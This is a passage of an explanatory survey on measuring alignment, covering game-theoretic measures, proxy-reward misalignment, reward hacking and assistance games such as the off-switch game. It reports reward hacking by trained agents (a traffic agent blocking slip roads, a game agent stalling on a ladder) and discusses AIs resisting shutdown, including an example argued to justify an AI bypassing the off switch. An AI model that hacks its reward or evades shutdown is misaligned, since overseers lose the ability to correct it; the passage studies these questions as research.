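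Stavrianos did not claim that this was the only correct measure, and pointed out that an implausible but very good outcome can change the gap drastically. Suppose the first player could also give up 10 so that the second gains 10. The first player would never do this, but the second player's individual best rises from 3 to 10. The best total is still 4, so the gap goes from −2 to −9.

The names of the inequalities can mislead. When both players withhold, they fall 4 short of the best possible total. This loss counts as a coordination loss, even though the players' incentives cause it rather than miscoordination in the usual sense. Even a perfectly enforced agreement could not remove the alignment gap of 2.

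### Kosoy's measure

Turner accepted an answer from Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, as a solution to the problem, while allowing that there might be other useful notions of alignment. Kosoy's measure is local. It takes A's strategy as fixed and compares what B does with the best and worst that B could have done for A:

alignment of B with A = (A's expected payoff − lowest B could cause) / (highest B could cause − lowest B could cause)

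In the donation game, B scores 1 on this measure for giving and 0 for withholding, whatever A does. If B gives with probability 0.3, B scores 0.3. At the equilibrium, both players withhold and score 0. If only one player gives, the giver scores 1 and the other scores 0, so the measure can represent one-sided concern.

However, options that nobody uses still affect the score. In the earlier example, the first player could leave both players with −100. If both withhold, the second player gets 0, when the first could have caused anything from −100 to 3. The first player now scores 100/103, or 0.97, for withholding, only because it could have done something much worse.

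Because B's own payoffs do not appear in the formula, the score describes the effect of B's action and not B's reasons for it. B therefore scores 1 for deliberately losing a zero-sum game, which Turner thought was right. To bring in B's incentives, one can assume that B plays a best response or that both players are at a Nash equilibrium. The second assumption fails in matching pennies, where A's equilibrium strategy is to choose heads half the time. B's choice then makes no difference to A's expected payoff, so the formula divides zero by zero. Kosoy's remedy is to let B choose after seeing A's choice. B then wins every time and scores 0.

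A score for one action may also be a poor guide to the next action. In the earlier example with options A, B and C, the AI that values them at 2, 0 and 1 scores 1 when A is available and 0 when it isn't. People who call an AI aligned usually mean that it would act well in a wide range of situations. The measure could cover all of them if the "game" were everything the AI ever does and its "strategy" were its whole program. But a high score would then mean only that the AI's behaviour is good for the human, which was already the goal.

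### The coco decomposition

Another approach is to divide the game itself. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, write every two-player game as the sum of a common-payoff game and a zero-sum game. If an outcome gives the players u₁ and u₂, each gets (u₁ + u₂)/2 in the common part. In the zero-sum part, the first player gets (u₁ − u₂)/2 and the second gets the negative of that. The donation game divides like this:

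| Outcome | Common part | Zero-sum part | Original game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Only the first gives | 1, 1 | −2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Only the second gives | 1, 1 | 2, −2 | 3, −1 |
| Neither gives | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The correlation depends on the relative size of these parts. For the first player, the squared differences from the average add up to 2 in the common part and 8 in the zero-sum part, so the correlation is (2 − 8)/(2 + 8) = −0.6. This formula works whenever the two players' payoffs have the same variance.

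Kalai and Kalai use the two parts to calculate a "cooperative-competitive" or coco value, which is what each player should get from a fair and efficient agreement. It is the highest payoff in the common part plus the payoff the player can guarantee in the zero-sum part (the minmax value). In the donation game, this is 2 + 0 = 2 for each player, which is also what each gets when both give.

*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011), the full version of their theory, includes an example that amounts to half of the donation game. One player can give up $1 so that the other gains $3, and the second player has no choice to make. The coco value is $1 for each player, so the first makes the sacrifice and the second pays them $2.

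Their other example has unequal players. Two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200, and they split the customers if they choose the same place. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. They could earn $680 together if the first took the beach and the second took the airport, so the common part is worth $340 to each. The zero-sum part is worth $100 to the first vendor and −$100 to the second. Adding the two parts gives coco values of $440 and $240. To reach them, the first vendor takes the beach, earns $600, and pays the second $160.

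The coco value requires binding agreements and side payments, and it treats payoffs as money, so a unit is worth the same to both players. It is therefore a standard for what the players could agree to, not a prediction of what they will do. The definition covers only two players because it uses the minmax value, which has the same limit. *Cooperative strategic games* (2021) defines a value that equals the coco value when there are two players.

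Unused options can matter here too, because they can serve as threats. Giving the first player an option that leaves both players at −100 would not change the coco value, because it hurts both equally. But if the option left the first player with −50 and the second with −100, the first player could guarantee 25 in the zero-sum part, and the coco values would become 27 and −23. The second player would be paying to avoid a threat, and would do better to refuse if it thought the first was bluffing.

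### What the numbers leave out

The next table compares the measures in four games. The first is the version of the donation game in which each player counts the sum of both payoffs, and the last is the version in which each counts its own payoff minus the other's. The third swaps the cost and the benefit, so a player who gives loses 3 and the other gains only 1.

| Game | Correlation | Alignment gap | Kosoy's measure at equilibrium | Coco value for each | Total payoff lost at equilibrium |
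|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each counts the sum | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Donation game | −0.6 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Cost and benefit reversed | −0.6 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each counts own minus other's | −1 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the four measures, only the coco value distinguishes the donation game from its reversed version. The correlation, the alignment gap and the score on Kosoy's measure are the same for both games, even though the players lose 4 by withholding in the donation game, while withholding is the best thing they can do in the reversed game. These three measures reflect how far the players' interests conflict, but not whether they can gain by cooperating.

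The loss is also zero at both ends of the scale, so it doesn't always grow as alignment falls. Turner made a similar point by defining defection as a player raising its own payoff while lowering the total, which is impossible in both common-payoff and constant-sum games. A score running from opposed to aligned therefore can't predict by itself how badly cooperation will fail.

An older measure is the index of conflict of interest, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod had proposed by 1970. In *Disagreement in Bargaining*, Malouf and Roth (1981) tested it experimentally, with similarly mixed results. It was a good predictor of how long people took to reach an agreement but not of how often they failed to reach one.

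### Same incentives, different interests

If a player's payoff increases by 10 whenever the other player gives, all its options improve equally, so its best response stays the same. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, state more generally that adding any function of the other players' actions to a player's payoff leaves that player's incentives unchanged. They call games that differ only in this way strategically equivalent. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) expresses the same condition by subtraction. Two games are strategically equivalent when subtracting one game's payoffs from the other's leaves a game in which no player's choice affects its own payoff.

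In the donation game, the benefit a player receives depends only on what the other player does, so changing its size doesn't affect incentives. In the table below, giving always lowers the giver's payoff by 1, but its effect on the other player's payoff varies.

| Effect of giving on the other player | Payoffs if both give | Correlation | Total payoff lost at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 3 | 2, 2 | −0.6 | 4 |
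| Gains 1 | 0, 0 | −1 | 0 |
| None | −1, −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Loses 1 | −2, −2 | 1 | 0 |

In every row, a player gets 1 more by withholding than by giving, and both players get 0 at the equilibrium. But the second row is a zero-sum game and the last is a common-payoff game, since "giving" there lowers both players' payoffs by 1. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) shows that a two-player game can have the same incentives as both a zero-sum game and a common-payoff game whenever its payoffs can be split into a part that depends on one player's action and a part that depends on the other's.

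No measure based only on incentives can therefore meet Turner's first requirement, because it would give the second and last rows the same number, when one should have the lowest value and the other the highest. A measure that gets both extremes right must also depend on something that doesn't affect how self-interested players choose.

Observing such players would not reveal the difference either. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) studies players who learn by trial and error without knowing one another's payoffs, using a learning process that is the same in any two strategically equivalent games. Two agents learning this way would come to withhold in all four rows, so their behaviour would not show whether they were missing out on a gain of 4 or avoiding a loss.

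Candogan and colleagues criticise dividing a game into common and zero-sum parts, because changes that don't affect incentives can alter both parts. They prefer to keep incentives separate, so they divide a game into three parts. The potential part has the same incentives as some common-payoff game, the harmonic part contains cycles like the one in matching pennies, and the nonstrategic part contains everything that depends only on the other players' actions.

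In the donation game, a player's potential part is 0.5 for withholding and −0.5 for giving. Its nonstrategic part is 2.5 if the other player gives and −0.5 if not. The harmonic part, which Candogan and colleagues associate with conflict between the players' interests, is zero. By their division, the standard example of a social dilemma therefore has no conflict in its incentives. It is a dilemma because each player's choice affects the other's payoff in a way that the player choosing has no reason to consider.

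They also proved that one can change the nonstrategic part of any game so that the equilibria in which no player randomises are exactly the Pareto optimal outcomes, those where no player can do better without another doing worse. Knowing the agents' incentives is therefore enough to find a game's equilibria, but judging whether those equilibria are any good also requires knowing how each agent's actions affect the others.

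### Does the payoff table settle the matter?

One objection to the whole search is that the payoff table already determines how aligned the players are, if the payoffs include everything they care about.

Turner replied that a payoff table lists how good each outcome is for each player but does not determine how the players choose. Players may make mistakes or follow a fixed habit. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. If you are certain to hunt the stag, a partner who goes after a hare leaves both of you worse off than one who joins you. The payoff table is the same with either partner, but the one who joins you seems better aligned with you.

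This reply works for occasional mistakes, but it is weaker when a player constantly acts against its supposed payoffs, because it's then doubtful that those payoffs describe what it wants. If the payoffs are money or points in an experiment, two players with the same table can care about each other to very different degrees, so we can't determine from the table how aligned they are. If the payoffs include everything the players care about, we can determine from the table how far their interests agree, but not how much good or harm they will do each other, since that also depends on how well they choose and which equilibrium they reach.

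## How much a human loses when an AI optimises a different reward

In the simplest case with a human and an AI, only the AI chooses, whereas in a game both players do. The AI acts on a proxy reward, a reward function that stands in for the one the human has in mind, and the human bears the result.

This is a version of the principal-agent problem in economics, which arises when a principal, such as a client, relies on an agent, such as a lawyer, who has interests of their own. According to a book review from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, unequal information is usually a key condition too. If the agent knows things that the principal doesn't, the principal can't negotiate and enforce a contract effectively.

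A lawyer brings interests to the job, and the contract has to counter them. In the simplest models, an AI's only interest is the reward function it is given, which acts as its contract, so any mistake in that function becomes part of the AI's goal. The human can then lose out even while seeing everything the AI does. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) treats objectives as one of three sources of misalignment, alongside information and the choice of principals.

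### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a human who cares about L attributes of the world and an AI whose proxy covers only J of them (J < L). The human's utility U rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The AI changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

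Suppose a recommender system affects watch time W and users' well-being B, and W + B can be at most 4. The human's utility is

U = (1 − 2^(−W)) + (1 − 2^(−B))

so each extra unit of either attribute is worth half as much as the one before. The proxy is watch time alone, and the system starts with W at 0 and B at 4.

| Watch time | Well-being | Human's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
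| 4 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 6 | −2 | −2.02 |
| 8 | −4 | −14.00 |
| 10 | −6 | −62.00 |

At first the human gains, because watch time is scarce and well-being is plentiful. After the second row, each further unit of watch time harms the human more than it helps. The AI continues until well-being reaches its floor. With a floor of 0, the human ends up where they started, but with a floor of −6, they end up at −62.

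Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this happens with any incomplete proxy under two conditions. First, for every number u, the feasible states worth at least u to the human form a closed and bounded set when the floors are ignored. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Second, some attribute missing from the proxy has a low enough floor. For any level of utility, however low, there is a floor that guarantees the human gets no more than that level once the AI has fully optimised the proxy, whatever route the AI takes.

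The first condition does not always hold. If the human's utility were W + B, it would be 4 in every row of the table, because enough watch time would make up for any loss of well-being. When the condition does hold, the reason is usually diminishing returns, as in the example. In a simulation with four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair as the proxy, and the human eventually ended up worse off than at the start each time.

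Neth (2026) objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the model covers only proxies that omit an attribute, although a proxy might include every attribute but weigh them too simply. Such a proxy can be just as bad: if the recommender's reward is W + 0.9B, for example, shifting a unit from well-being to watch time still raises the reward by 0.1, so the AI still drives well-being to its floor.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, proved a general version for worlds where the attributes are bounded. The Pareto frontier is the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. Optimising some proxy that rises with every attribute will push the human's utility down to η or below if and only if the human values at least one state on the frontier at η or less.

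### Two remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is to let the AI's instructions refer to the full state of the world. The AI still tries to raise only the proxy's attributes, but it must keep all the others constant. Raising a suitable proxy then raises the human's utility by the same amount. The human's possible gain depends on how many resources are unused. If the recommender starts with W at 0 and B at 2, it can raise watch time to 2 and the human's utility from 0.75 to 1.5. If it starts with B at 4, it can't raise watch time without reducing well-being. The remedy is also hard to apply, because the AI has to avoid affecting a large number of things that nobody has listed.

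The second remedy is to let the human change the proxy, or switch the AI off, at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing if the AI can destroy a lot of well-being for a tiny rise in watch time before the human reacts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the AI is efficient, meaning it reduces other attributes only to free resources for those in the proxy. The human should then choose the attributes with the highest "sensitivity", the utility gained per unit of resources used, for the proxy.

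In the example, watch time is initially 16 times as sensitive as well-being, so the human makes it the proxy. The sensitivities become equal when both attributes reach 2, and the human stops the AI there, where utility is highest. With more attributes, this method can stop short of the best state. Combining the remedies makes the process converge to the best state, because the human repeatedly chooses the most and least sensitive attributes as the proxy while the AI keeps the rest constant. But this requires a human who can measure sensitivities and an AI that moves slowly enough for the human to keep up.

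Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, developed a practical way to update a proxy. They train a policy on the proxy and ask a person to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy. A neural network learns from the answers how to correct the proxy, mainly by lowering rewards that were too high, and they repeat the cycle with the corrected proxy. On standard test problems, this method did at least as well as the alternatives and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward function from scratch.

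### Almost aligned rewards

If a proxy and the human's reward function rank two policies in opposite orders, switching between those policies can increase the proxy reward while making things worse for the human. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a pair of reward functions hackable. They proved that, when the AI can use any policy, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives all policies the same value.

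Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The human values each clean room at 1, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot simply chooses a set of rooms, the two rewards are not hackable, because a set that is worse for the human never scores higher on the proxy. They become hackable if the robot can also choose at random. Cleaning only the kitchen is worth 1 to the human and 0 under the proxy, while cleaning only the attic, half the time, is worth 0.5 on average under both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward by 0.5 and lowers the human's reward by 0.5.

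Limiting the AI to policies within some small margin of the best doesn't help, because the theorem still holds. There are always exceptions when the set of policies is finite, as with the robot that can't randomise, but they can be fragile. If the human values the three rooms at 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that values them equally is not hackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy becomes hackable, because it prefers cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2.5 to the human, to cleaning the kitchen alone.

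Although "almost aligned" therefore can't mean that every improvement according to the proxy is safe, it can still mean that the possible losses are small. Suppose a human values options A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, and an AI values them at 2, 1.01 and 0. A lottery that gives A with probability 0.503 and C otherwise is worth 1.006 to both. The AI prefers B to this lottery, but the human loses 0.006 if B replaces it. So the rewards are hackable, but no change that the AI prefers can make the human lose more than 0.01.

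Skalse and colleagues consider their definition arguably too strict. It takes into account policies that score badly on the proxy but are good for the human, even though an AI optimising the proxy is unlikely to find them. They also point out that a hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking.

### Rewarding the means

In some environments, a slight error is enough to cause the worst possible result. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. The AI starts in a common state, which earns a reward of 0. It must pass through a means state, which earns −1, to reach the end state that the human wants, which earns M. It then returns to the common state.

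The AI can stay or try to move on. Trying always succeeds from the means, but from the common state it succeeds only with a small probability ε at each step. Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01, so the AI waits 100 steps on average before it reaches the means again. Now suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the means a reward of 5 instead of −1.

| Policy | Average reward per step, human's | Average reward per step, proxy |
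|---|---|---|
| Always try to move on | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stop at the means | −1 | 5 |

The AI stops at the means and never reaches the end, so the human gets −1 per step, the lowest average possible. Any reward above 0.99 for the means would have this effect, even though the end is worth 100. If ε were 0.1, a reward of 5 would do no harm. The AI would keep moving, because it could return to the end often enough to average 8.75 per step under the proxy reward.

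Marklund and colleagues argue that such errors are likely when an AI learns a reward function from people's choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. Standard methods assume that a choice reflects only the rewards in the observed behaviour, not what the person expects to follow from it. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people look ahead and the data compare single steps, the learned reward of a state equals its long-term value plus a constant. In the three-state example, an AI that optimises this learned reward stops at the means for any M above about 1.01.

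Similarly, in an experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a learned reward function stayed indefinitely on the top rung of a ladder that the player has to climb on the way to a key. Potential shaping can also reward progress, but it avoids this problem because the rewards it adds cancel out over time.

### Which distance is small

The two reward functions in the three-state example look almost the same, and with uniform coverage the EPIC distance between them is only 0.026. If the discount is 0.99 and the AI starts in the common state, the human still loses about 145 in total return. This is consistent with the regret bounds, which guarantee small losses when the distance is small enough, because the EPIC bound here allows a loss of more than 40,000.

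A STARC distance, which takes the environment's transitions into account, gives a very different answer. With "always stay" as the fixed policy in its formula, moving on from the means once is better than staying there by 198 under the human's reward function, but worse by 396 under the proxy. The other entries are tiny, so the standard versions of the two reward functions point in almost exactly opposite directions, and the distance is 1.00 to two decimal places on a scale from 0 to 1.

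But a small STARC distance can also mislead, because the constant in its guarantee depends on the environment. Suppose a human values a million options at evenly spaced numbers from 0 to just under 1. An AI assigns the same values, except that it values the worst option at 1. The STARC distance based on L₂ size is about 0.002, yet the AI picks the worst option. The constant for this environment must be at least 577, so the distance would have to be far smaller to rule out a serious loss.

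Cross and colleagues studied this kind of error in a setting where no state is perfect in the human's eyes and training guarantees only that the AI's values, a proxy for the human's, differ from them in at most a certain share of states. If that share allows even one disagreement, some proxy that meets the guarantee leads to the worst state. In their example, an AI controls two railway switches with four possible settings. It agrees with the human about three settings but gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. In a continuous world, such proxies exist however strict the limit on disagreement. Cross and colleagues stress that they proved only that these proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

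In the recommender example, the proxy and the human's reward rank states in the same order as watch time rises from 0 to 2, and in the opposite order beyond that. A designer who compared the two rewards only between 0 and 2 would find no difference in their rankings.

### When a proxy stays safe

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from this kind of local agreement. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r over the situations that arise under some base policy, such as ordinary human driving. They say that hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy. For any new policy that does only what the base policy sometimes does, they proved that

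true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. χ² measures how much more often the new policy visits some states and actions than the base policy does. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 2. If χ² is 4, the true gain is at least 1. If χ² is 16, the lower bound is −0.5, so the true reward might have fallen.

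Laidlaw and colleagues tested this by penalising χ² during training. The table gives the median true reward, with traffic and glucose in thousands.

| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose monitoring | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

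Without the penalty, the cars in the traffic simulation raised the average speed by blocking the motorway's slip roads, which kept other cars waiting indefinitely. Results with the penalty were better than the base policy's in all three simulations, though only slightly in the pandemic simulation. These results are for the best of several penalty strengths, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the true reward.

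The usual penalty in training language models compares the probabilities of actions in each situation, not how often each situation arises, and it worked less well in these simulations. In glucose monitoring, giving slightly less insulin at each step looks like a small change, but over time it takes patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends the approach by training a policy against all proxies that are sufficiently correlated with the true reward, instead of just one.

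Stopping early can also keep a proxy useful. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of methods with a single setting for optimisation strength, the true reward either moves in one direction as the strength increases or changes direction exactly once. If it rises and then falls, as in the recommender example, there is a single best strength at which to stop, but finding it requires some information about the true reward.

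Whether there is a turning point can depend on how often extreme values occur. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) considers a proxy equal to the true goal plus an error. If extreme values are more common in the goal than in the error, selecting for a high proxy score keeps helping. As extreme errors become more common, further selection becomes useless and then harmful.

A proxy can also cause losses without any hacking. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a case where a proxy gives a mediocre reward to a bad output that a language model already produces more often than the best one. Training can stall around the bad output before reaching the best one, even though the best one still has the highest reward.

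Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a proxy must contain for a highly capable AI to optimise it safely. Under their assumptions, the minimum number of bits grows as safe outcomes become rarer and as any particular outcome becomes harder to bring about. If even a capable AI can rarely achieve a given outcome, the proxy has to identify many safe alternatives. For an AI that maintains a company's software, they suggest that the proxy could need millions or billions of terabytes.

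That estimate depends heavily on the assumption that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about others, or at least nothing about those outside the same cluster. Human values are probably more regular. Someone who objects to a blackout in one city will object to one in another, and a proxy that captured such regularities would need much less information.

Marklund and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However tight the limit on information, there is some proxy and some limited strength of optimisation that does better than the best policies available without any information, unless those policies all turn out equally good. But limiting the AI also limits how much good it can do. To get round this, they suggest that the AI could keep learning the human's preferences while it acts, instead of treating its first proxy as final.

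## Assistance games: one shared reward that the AI does not know

An AI that keeps learning what a human wants needs a goal that stays the same while its beliefs change. In an assistance game, the human and the AI have the same reward function, but only the human knows what it is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that the AI in its model has no interests of its own, unlike the agent in a principal-agent problem. Misalignment in the model comes entirely from what the AI doesn't know about the human's reward.

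Inverse reinforcement learning, the older method their model is named after, infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. A robot shouldn't adopt that function as its own. If it watches someone make coffee every morning, it should learn that the person wants coffee, but it shouldn't start wanting coffee itself. In an assistance game, the robot's goal is for the person to get what they want.

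### The formal game

A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game, the original kind of assistance game, is a Markov game with states S, actions A_H for the human and A_R for the robot, and three further parts:

- Θ, the possible values of a reward parameter θ
- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward that both players receive
- P₀(s₀, θ), the probability of each starting state and parameter

The parameter θ can be a single number or a full description of a task. The game starts with a random draw of s₀ and θ from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and then see each other's actions. A solution is a pair of policies with the highest expected total reward.

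Finding the best policies for two players with different information is extremely hard in general, because each has a private history that the other must reason about. In this game, the only private information is θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore imagine a coordinator who sees only what both players see, and so does not know θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule that lists an action for every possible θ. This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process, a problem for a single agent who cannot see part of the state. Each state is a pair (s, θ), so there are |S| × |Θ| states. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the coordinator can match the return of any pair of policies. Some optimal pair therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, meaning the probability it gives to each θ.

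The reduced problem can still be very large. With 20 possible values of θ and 4 human actions, the coordinator has 4²⁰, or about a trillion, rules to choose from at each step. The solution also assumes that the two players can agree on their policies in advance, but a human can't be programmed to follow a policy.

### Teaching instead of performing

The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The human first makes two items. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

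Suppose θ is 0.49. Someone only performing the task would make two staples, which are worth 1.02, instead of one of each, which are worth 1. But the robot would then infer that θ is below 0.5, take the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples.

| Human makes | Robot then makes | Total reward if θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 45.08 |

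The human gives up 0.02 at first but gains 4.10 from the robot's better choice. Making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), which is less than the 51 from making one of each when θ is above 41/92. By the same reasoning for paperclips, the human should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who was just performing the task would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

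The robot in this example expects the human to act as an expert who ignores it, but the human still does better by teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same in simulations where a robot inferred rewards from a path across a grid. An expert path went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, while an instructive path visited both valuable areas. Robots that learned from instructive paths had lower regret.

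### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues also used an assistance game, this time with a single decision, to study when an AI would let a human switch it off. The AI can take a particular action at once, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action to the human, who either approves it or switches the AI off. Being off is worth 0. The human knows what the action is worth, but the AI knows only how probable each possible value is.

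Suppose the action is worth +2 with probability 0.7 and −3 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 1.4 − 0.9 = 0.5 on average. A reliable human approves the action if it is worth +2 and vetoes it otherwise, so deferring is worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 on average. The gain of 0.9 is the expected loss that the veto prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an AI never loses by deferring to a rational human, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

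People make mistakes, though. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability p, deferring is worth

0.7 × 2 × (1 − p) − 0.3 × 3 × p = 1.4 − 2.3p

This falls to 0.5 when p is about 0.39, and beyond that the AI does better by acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch.

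*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the calculation to any beliefs and lets the error rate depend on whether the action is good or bad. Here, if the human vetoes nothing, deferring is worth 0.5, the same as acting at once. If the human vetoes every bad action but also vetoes some good ones by mistake, the AI has no reason to defer once the mistakes reach 64% of good actions. The paper treats an erring human as a rational player with the opposite payoffs, so that part of the game becomes zero-sum even though the AI is trying to help.

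The advantage of deferring also disappears if the AI knows what the action is worth, or if its reward function differs from the human's. The next table gives the AI's expected reward in each case. In the last row, the action is worth +2 or −3 to the human as before, but always +2 to the AI.

| AI's reward for the action | Acting at once | Deferring, reliable human | Deferring, human errs 10% of the time |
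|---|---|---|---|
| Shared and uncertain, +2 or −3 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.17 |
| Shared and known to be +2 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Its own, always +2 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.32 |

Deferring to a reliable human is worth 1.4 in both the first and last rows. In the first row, the veto prevents a loss for the AI. In the last row, it makes the AI miss a reward 30% of the time, and learning more about what the human wants would not change that.

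Deferring differs from acting at once only when the human uses the veto, so an AI prefers to defer if the actions the human would veto are bad on average by the AI's own reward function. An AI that is uncertain about a shared reward meets this condition as long as the human is reliable enough. The condition fails if the AI is certain of its own reward function and that function rates the vetoed actions as good on average. But some differences between the reward functions are harmless. If the bad outcome were worth −1 to the AI instead of −3, acting would be worth 1.1 and deferring 1.4, so the AI would still defer.

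Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an AI is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, so making it as uncertain as possible would not be best. Uncertainty beyond that strengthens the AI's reason to defer but makes it worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

### Longer games and private information

The result depends on the game having only one decision. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, by Freedman and Gleave, considers a game with 100 rounds and two possible actions, worth −1 and +1. The AI proposes the first action, and the human tells it to shut down. The AI learns that this action is bad, but it stays on to propose the second, which may still earn something. Adding a "wait" button solves this problem because the human can then reject one action without ending the game, and an order to shut down means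 that nothing else is worth doing.

The calculation also assumes that asking does not lower the reward. In the running example, deferring stops being worthwhile if a question lowers the reward by more than 0.9. Freedman and Gleave doubt that anyone would want an AI that never acted without permission, such as a household robot that asked before picking up each mug. In the cases they studied, an AI that failed to defer usually paused or asked about something else and was unlikely to carry out the rejected action.

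Even a perfectly rational human may lack information that the AI has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI has code that will delete some files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the AI knows which version the code is for. All four combinations of versions are equally likely.

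| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where the average reward is −1, and approve on version 2.0, where it is +2. This gives an expected reward of 1. The two do better if the AI asks only about code for version 2.0 and runs code for version 1.0 without asking, since that code can at worst fail harmlessly. This raises the expected reward to 1.75. So an AI that shares the human's reward function is sometimes right to bypass the off switch.

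Garber and colleagues proved that if the human knows everything the AI knows, the AI can always defer without loss. But they also found games in which giving the human somewhat more information makes the AI defer less. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies a related problem, in which an AI that shares the human's reward function takes actions that leave the human less informed than other actions would.

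### When the AI's beliefs are wrong

The examples so far assume that the AI's probabilities are correct. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that an off switch is needed most when something in the AI's design has gone wrong. In Carey's example, one action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, with equal probability, while a second action is always worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programming mistake has reversed a sign, so that the AI counts the −50 as +54. A faulty AI takes the first action whatever it learns about θ. In the 5% of cases where the AI is faulty and θ is 1, this loses 50. The average loss across all cases is 2.5, which is more than the human can make up in the other cases.

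A shutdown button does not help if the AI treats the human's order only as evidence about θ, because the faulty AI prefers to carry on whichever value θ has. If the designers build in a rule that the AI must obey the button, the human can request the second action and then order a shutdown if the AI does something else. This raises the expected reward to 0.9, but the faulty AI still has a reason to avoid situations where the human can press the button. Carey concludes that safety should depend on one small, carefully checked component rather than on the whole prior and reward model being right.

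One reply is to include more features in the AI's model than it seems to need. According to *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), a robot is less obedient than it should be if its model omits something the human cares about, and more obedient if the model includes irrelevant features. The robot with extra features still does better for the human than one that obeys every order. A robot with a good model should also nearly always obey its first order, so frequent early disagreement is a sign that the model is missing something.

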